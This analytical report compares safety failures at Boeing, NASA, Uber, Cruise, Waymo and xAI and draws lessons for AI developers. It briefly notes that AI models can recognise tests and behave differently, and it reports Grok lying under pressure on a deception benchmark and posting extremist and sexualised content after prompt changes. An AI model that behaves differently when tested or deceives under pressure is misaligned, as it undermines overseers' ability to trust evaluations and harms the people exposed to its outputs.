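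*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the 737 MAX program to competition with Airbus. After Airbus announced a more efficient A320, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Boeing also wanted regulators to treat the result as a variant of the old 737, so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs, and the MCAS software was supposed to compensate. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it much more power over the aircraft while letting it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable.

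Several people at Boeing had seen the danger. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Airline pilots knew less, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

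The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers who raised concerns. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it assumed pilots now knew what to do. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The Ethiopian crew followed the instruction to cut the electric power that MCAS was using, but they were flying too fast to turn the control wheel back by hand.

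Of the three cases, this one best fits the claim that misjudging people leads to a loss of control. In Dobbe's terms, Boeing had a wrong model of the crew, who were part of its own system. Like Tesla's Autopilot, MCAS depended on a person to step in when it failed, and Boeing never properly tested whether an ordinary pilot would do so when surprised and surrounded by alarms. The mistake also saved Boeing a lot of money, because a more realistic view of pilots might have led to simulator training, which Boeing had promised customers they would not need. This makes it very hard to tell whether Boeing failed to understand how pilots would react or preferred not to know.

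Past success was misleading here as well. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing pointed regulators to the good record of a similar system on a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors.

Barkett and colleagues present the 737 MAX as a case of normalised deviance, but the concept doesn't fit very well. Airlines had not spent years learning to accept mounting damage to the aircraft. Most of the important decisions came before it carried any passengers, and they look more like the result of ordinary commercial pressure on engineering.

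### Research on organisations that rarely fail

While Perrow was studying failures, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies. The psychologist Karl Weick later developed their ideas.

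Their findings suggest an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. An aircraft carrier has a strict military hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor can call off a landing. People in such organisations also check each other's work, and when something fails, they try to improve the system before looking for someone to blame. They treat small irregularities as evidence about the state of the whole system, whereas NASA came to treat damage to its O-rings as an acceptable risk.

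The Berkeley group chose organisations that were already succeeding, which makes it hard to know whether these habits caused the success. Perrow describes the reverse problem in accident investigations. Investigators find conditions A and B at the site of a disaster and blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and no accident. Leveson and colleagues also objected in 2009 that aircraft carriers do well-understood, repetitive work and can stop flying when conditions are bad, so their methods may not suit a new technology.

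The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The organisation that controlled the weapons had discipline, generous funding and overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes, so it should have been highly reliable if any organisation could be. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the Berkeley group. Sagan therefore searched the records for near misses.

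He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring meant that the alarm set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. The bomber was there to report whether the station had been destroyed if contact with it was lost. An accidental nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and looked like a Soviet attack.

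Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He added that organisations often learn the wrong lessons, or none, because they understand only part of what they are doing and the groups inside them protect their own interests. Perrow welcomed this conclusion. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that any organisation could avoid accidents forever.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose one organisation has a 1% chance of disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. Given enough time, both will almost certainly have one, as Perrow would expect. But over 50 years, the first has about a 39% chance and the second about 5%. Good organisation can be well worth having even if it only delays the accident. Delay is less reassuring where a single failure would be irreversible and many organisations are running the risk at once.

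### Safety climate and accidents in numbers

Case studies show how something can happen, but not how often. To find out how often, psychologists have surveyed large numbers of workers about safety climate, the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can easily measure. Safety climate is workers' shared impression of how much their employer really values safety. A typical question is whether managers ignore it when people take shortcuts to meet a deadline.

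*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) looked more closely at whether safety climate or injuries came first, by separating studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from those that counted them before it.

| Relationship | Correlation | Variance explained |
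|---|---|---|
| A group's shared climate and its accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 15% |
| One worker's view of the climate and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 2% |
| Organisation's climate and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 6% |
| Injuries and the organisation's later climate (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 | 8% |

Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that groups with a better safety climate tend to have fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other, so a correlation of −0.39 explains about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. The other 85% comes from other factors, such as how dangerous the work is, counting errors and luck.

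That is large enough to matter. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 63% of groups with a better-than-average climate will have fewer accidents than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At a correlation of −0.24, the figure is about 58%. Luck also limits how high any such correlation could be. A team that averages one accident a year will often have none or two in a given year, whatever its climate.

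The last two rows of the table fit least well with the view that culture drives safety. Past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety, so some of the apparent effect of climate on accidents in one-off surveys is probably an effect of accidents on climate. Beus and colleagues also found that some questionnaires inflated the relationship by including questions about things other than climate. Managers' perceived commitment to safety was the part of climate that predicted injuries most robustly.

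Most of this evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, but AI developers have more in common with nuclear plants. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 employees at 63 US nuclear power sites and compared their answers with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's findings. Sites with a better safety culture tended to perform better, but the correlations were modest, and the evidence was stronger for performance in the same year as the survey than in the year after.

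With only 63 sites, such estimates are very imprecise. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 in size to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of −0.3 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.06 and −0.51. The sites also shared a regulator, an industry body and similar equipment, so the worst may not have been very bad. A wider range of companies could show a stronger relationship.

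These studies counted injuries and minor faults because disasters are too rare to measure, but a company's good record on those can hide serious problems with larger hazards. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its dangerous processes were safe. The claim about AI developers relies on a similar inference, from everyday harm to loss of control, and could be wrong in the same way.

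### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the earlier disasters and argue that AI companies now have all four at once:

- Production pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release.
- Past success gives false assurance, because each model released without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer.
- Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide, often without anyone hiding anything.
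- Independent oversight is weak, because companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. Safety staff may leave and safety policies may change often at a company drifting towards disaster, but also at one that is learning. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether a company's policies change in response to new safety findings or to rivals' releases, but they haven't yet done this. Their three cases also all ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations with the same four problems avoided one.

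Kroll and colleagues warn companies that accept this diagnosis against treating culture as an operating system to install, a habit the sociologist Susan Silbey has observed among engineers. They cite experiments on team decisions in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect because everyone knew the dissent was an exercise. Critics need independence, access to information and influence over the decision. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, was allowed to speak, but his objections did not change the decision.

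A commitment made before the pressure arrives can work. Kroll and colleagues give an example from the technology industry, where large internet companies keep their services very reliable by giving each one an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes a month. If it is down for longer, the company delays new features until the service is stable. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires them to explain their decision afterwards.

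The example shows that software companies can be highly reliable, which counts against the idea that their technology is too unusual for ordinary safety methods. But an internet company already has a reason to be reliable, because it loses money for every minute its service is down. When safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulators.

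The analogy between aviation and AI is weakest on operating experience. Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft makers can't test for that long, so they rely on well-understood parts and physical laws. Navaie (2026) discusses the aviation standard in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* but declines to apply it to AI. AI has no comparable accident records, no agreed list of ways it can fail and no stable conditions in which to measure failures. AI developers also have far less knowledge of their systems' parts and the laws governing them. They often replace their models within months, so even a long clean record would mostly describe products no longer in use.

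The 737 MAX is the most useful comparison. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but one modified control system made much of that experience irrelevant. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor much more than the MAX differed from earlier 737s, yet its developer may cite the predecessor's record as evidence that the new model will behave well.

Tests of AI models are also harder to trust than tests of hardware such as an O-ring, because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Outside checks could help, although they seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could still be as high as 28%.

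Normalisation of deviance also requires an existing norm. Ray could say that the shuttle's joint violated industry practice on O-rings, because such a practice existed. AI developers have few established standards, so an unsafe habit may become normal practice across the industry without ever looking like a deviation.

Some differences favour AI companies. They can record everything an agent does and rerun a failure many times, whereas NASA could not rerun the Challenger launch. Kroll and colleagues consider software easier to trace fully than many physical products, although developers rarely record the reasons for their decisions. AI companies also talk about catastrophic risk much more openly than Boeing or the nuclear industry did before their accidents. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this awareness is enough if the organisational structure stays the same. The loss of Columbia supports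 their view, because NASA already had a detailed public account of how it lost Challenger and still lost a second shuttle in much the same way.

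## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo compared

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems whose accidents have been investigated as thoroughly as the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters. Comparing Uber, Cruise and Waymo is also close to a controlled experiment, because all three fitted ordinary cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), mapped their routes in advance and tested on public roads in the western United States. An Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one along the road in 2023, while Waymo now runs a large taxi service without drivers.

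### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. A woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road from the left, at a place with no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

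| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
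| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it kept treating her as something new. It also assumed that pedestrians would cross only at crossings. Anywhere else, it needed a steady record of a person's movements to predict that they would cross, and it had discarded hers.

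The braking rules made the mistake worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second for the operator to act. After that, it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even braking as soon as it recognised the emergency would only have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

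The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking. Uber had switched this off during automated driving because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the two systems could issue conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

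Uber knew that people cross roads in the wrong place, but it had not built that knowledge into its software. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had fixed the software by September, and in the company's own simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

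Uber also misjudged its operators. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the drive looking down. She had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Psychologists call such inattention automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine improves. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

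Each Uber car originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber removed the second in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the 11 months before the crash, but they usually watched in-car recordings only after someone reported a problem. The crash operator's supervisor did not recall reviewing any recordings of her.

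Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The unit's rules required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but traced Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision to the company's safety culture.

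Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, warned executives by email that the cars were often having damaging accidents because of mistakes by the operators or the software. The Information, a technology news site, reported the warning that December.

Misjudging people led to a failure of control in Tempe, but Uber misjudged them largely because it didn't use what its staff already knew. The case is stronger evidence for a link between competence and control than for one between social understanding and control.

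### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at about 19 mph and stopped for a moment. The taxi then drove another 20 feet with her underneath, reaching nearly 8 mph.

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behaviour. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

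Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the woman, but would not have driven on afterwards. Just before the impact, the lidar detected little of her except a raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision instead of stopping at once. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in Cruise's map. The car finally stopped because the software registered a fault when one wheel turned differently from the others.

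Pulling out of traffic makes sense after most minor collisions, but it is dangerous if somebody may be under the car, and Cruise had not given the car a reliable way to detect that. To close this gap in its hazard analysis, Cruise would have needed to imagine possible accidents more than to understand society.

Cruise's conduct over the next day was much worse than its engineering. At 3:45 a.m., one of its directors told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed this at 6:45, but Cruise kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

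Before a briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video and answer any questions. The presenter's home internet connection kept failing, the regulators did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the video a few hours later, but its first two written reports left out the dragging. A paralegal prepared both reports, and nobody senior reviewed the second.

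California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings, but did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone. This is probably the plausible account most favourable to Cruise, because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

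Management's role is clearest in the decision to keep Cruise's cars on the road after the crash. The next day, the company's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence didn't justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Driverless Cruise cars stayed on the road for about three more weeks with the same fault. Neither report establishes that bad management caused the dragging itself. Quinn Emanuel did not examine the safety of the cars, and Exponent did not examine the company's culture.

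In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that such conduct is normal at technology companies but unacceptable in industries where mistakes kill people. If so, Cruise's managers may have been competent by the standards they knew, but those standards were wrong for a company running self-driving cars.

### Waymo's record

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, and counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. The percentages below come from Waymo's June 2026 update. EVwire, a trade newsletter, expresses the same results in numbers of crashes avoided, and the last two columns are calculated from those numbers.

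| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag inflated | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

The 94% figure is based on about three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in serious crashes could be from about 82% to 99%, which is very large even at the low end. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare on their own, since average American drivers would have had only two or three over the same distance.

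These are Waymo's own calculations, and Hawkins (2026), writing in The Verge about the previous update, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside analysis from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, broadly supports Waymo's results. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. On that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

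Waymo has also had failures. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 cars because of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. None of the collisions had injured anyone, and Waymo had already installed the fix.

A more troubling problem was that Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving round one in Atlanta. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of which came after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused. It issued a recall in December, but the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

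That same month, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash too.

The school bus failures resemble Uber's mistake in Tempe because in both cases the software mishandled a common situation that any local driver would recognise. Waymo's response was also less impressive than its crash statistics, since its first fix didn't work and it kept the cars running near schools in the meantime. No child was hurt in the Austin incidents, but that is partly luck. A company that took comfort from it would be repeating NASA's mistake of treating earlier successful shuttle flights as evidence that O-ring damage was acceptable.

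### How much of the difference comes from care

The strongest evidence for the claim is how differently Uber and Waymo responded to people's tendency to stop paying attention when they supervise an automated car. In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised. Cameras in the cars recorded employees using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that would not need a human to take over. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters about this in October 2017, just as Uber was removing the second operator from its cars.

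Waymo understood how people behave around its technology, changed its design as a result and ended up with a system it could control better. But it still used human operators for testing. In June 2018 one apparently fell asleep, switched the system off by touching a pedal and hit a motorway barrier. Nobody was hurt, but with slightly worse luck the crash might have killed someone, as Uber's did in Tempe.

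Chance also makes it hard to judge Cruise's safety from one crash. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the San Francisco crash. Over that distance, the chance of at least one crash with a serious injury would have been about 66% at the human rate in Waymo's comparison, and about 7% at Waymo's current rate. A single serious crash is therefore consistent with Cruise's cars being about as safe as human drivers, and does not rule out that they were safer. Nobody can settle the question with a proper crash rate, because the IIHS researchers could get mileage figures only for Waymo.

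The companies also differed in ways that have little to do with care:

- **Time.** Waymo had a four-year start on Cruise and six years on Uber's unit, and its published crash rates come from a much later and more mature system than the one Uber was testing in 2018.
- **Place.** Waymo launched its first driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and good weather. Cruise launched in San Francisco, which is much denser, although at first it ran only late at night and avoided the city centre.
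- **Money.** Google and its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to wait years for revenue. Cruise was not poor, since GM spent more than $10 billion on it, but it was under pressure to expand quickly to other cities.

A company with enough money and time can more easily be patient and careful, so Waymo's record is partly a product of its incentives. Technical approach explains less of the difference between the companies, since all three used similar sensors and detailed maps.

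The comparison supports a connection between organisational competence and control, most clearly at Uber, where investigators traced the crash to particular management decisions. It gives only modest support to the idea that understanding social consequences prevents loss of control, because Cruise's worst misjudgement of the public concerned what it owed regulators and reporters, and came after the car had dragged the woman. Weak leadership could have caused both the dragging and the misjudgement, as the common-cause route predicts, but neither outside report shows that it did.

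### Whether carelessness was punished

Regulators did little before Uber's crash. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator on board, and federal safety reports were voluntary. The NTSB found that 16 companies had submitted a report by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing within eight days of the fatal crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the death, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with a new safety department, two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. Two years later, it gave its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Heavy losses and the pandemic probably influenced that decision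 more than the crash did.

Regulators had acted on Cruise before its October crash. NHTSA opened an investigation into its cars in December 2022, and in August 2023 Cruise halved its fleet at the request of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise suffered more than Uber after the October crash, but its fines were small. It first offered the utilities commission $75,000, and its penalties from the commission, NHTSA and the federal prosecutors came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what GM had spent on the company. Losing its permit did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 cars and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and Vogt resigned. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

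The developer that kept its permits won most of the market, because one bad crash could take a rival off the road. In the simplest race model, by contrast, precautions only slow a developer down. The penalty for a crash depended on a regulator that could suspend a licence and on an injury too public to hide for long. It fell mainly on the self-driving businesses and the people who worked in them. Uber itself did well, and since 2025 passengers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to book Waymo's cars through its app.

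## xAI's Grok: repeated public failures in 2025 and 2026

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2023. Its failures are easy to see because it answers in public on Musk's social network, X, whenever a user tags it in a post. But there has been no equivalent of a crash investigation, so outsiders know about the failures mostly from xAI's own statements, from journalists and, since early 2026, from lawsuits whose allegations remain unproven.

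Two of the three main episodes began with Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. A developer can change this prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the change affects every user at once.

### The unauthorised instruction of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and it was users who noticed. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and presumably skipped any testing too.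 xAI did not name the person.

The company had already had a warning in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI gave the same explanation both times. So one employee could still rewrite Grok's instructions for everybody three months after the company learned that this was possible.

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. These are fairly basic precautions for a product with millions of users. The episode looks like a failure of organisational competence rather than a gap in the model's knowledge of South African politics, because Grok had followed its instructions and xAI had failed to control who could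 write them.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI made the next change deliberately. Over the 4 July weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and other users got it to write violent rape scenes. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

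xAI traced the posts to a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok had brought back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which is a dangerous instruction when a neo-Nazi wrote the post. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

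The precautions xAI had promised in May did not prevent this. Publishing the system prompt did not help, because the old instructions reached Grok through other code. A team watching around the clock should have noticed a chatbot praising Hitler in much less than 16 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first statement, in which the company thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly. xAI's later explanation did not mention any test of the update before release.

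Somebody who knew X's users would have tested for this. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users of Twitter, as X was then called, had got it to praise Hitler. The July episode fits the testing route well because xAI misjudged how people would use Grok and did not catch the problem beforehand. For most of a day, its chatbot did something the company clearly did not want.

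Musk's own comments suggest that the problem went deeper than one bad update. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and "mechahitler", and that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. Maginative reproduces the post. If that is right, xAI could not get the behaviour it wanted even when its owner was personally trying. (It also suited Musk to present a bad decision as a hard technical problem.)

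xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after it had disabled the bot. Within a week, it had to correct two more faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and sometimes gave that as the answer. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. A tester could have found both faults by asking very ordinary questions.

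### What xAI published about safety

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices, but said that they at least tested for safety and documented what they found. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. At the time, xAI had not published the results, so nobody outside could check how good the tests were.

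xAI was also late with its general safety policy. It published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline. It published the final version on 20 August, together with a report on Grok 4, which it had released six weeks earlier.

The policy does address loss of control, mainly as a problem of deception. It relies on the MASK benchmark, which measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below 50%. Grok 4 scored 43%, and Grok 4.1, released that November, scored 49% in its reasoning mode. A limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time under pressure is very loose. The limit also covers only the model, whereas the May and July failures came from instructions that staff and code had added afterwards. xAI has received low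 grades in comparative safety indexes, partly for its thin documentation.

One former employee alleges problems beyond poor documentation. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns. In the complaint, Kim says he repeatedly objected that xAI was not prioritising safety, and worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. If a court finds these claims true, they would support the common-cause route, in which the same managers disregard warnings of every kind.

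### Sexualised images of real people

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. People immediately used it to ask Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). About 23,000 of these appeared to show children. A separate analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

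The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in guessing ages could widen that range. The nonprofit counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the nonprofit also did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented. The estimate of three million therefore does not measure how many images were made without consent. But two separate analyses found sexualised images in the millions, so there is little doubt that the scale was very large.

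xAI had reason to expect it. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge had tried the "spicy" mode of Grok's video generator and got topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December 2026, alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to producing abuse images of children, although Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings.

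It is much less clear what testing the company did. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several standard protections, including adequate attempts by testers to make it misbehave before release, filters on prompts and images, and outside evaluations. The company replied that it screens every prompt and image, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. That reply, from November 2026, describes the present system, so it does not establish what protections existed in December 2025.

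Virginia's lawyers found some of their best evidence in Grok's published system prompts. The prompts instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). After the May episode, xAI had promised to publish the prompts, among other precautions. Publishing them did not prevent the harm, but it helped outsiders show that someone at the company had written these permissions.

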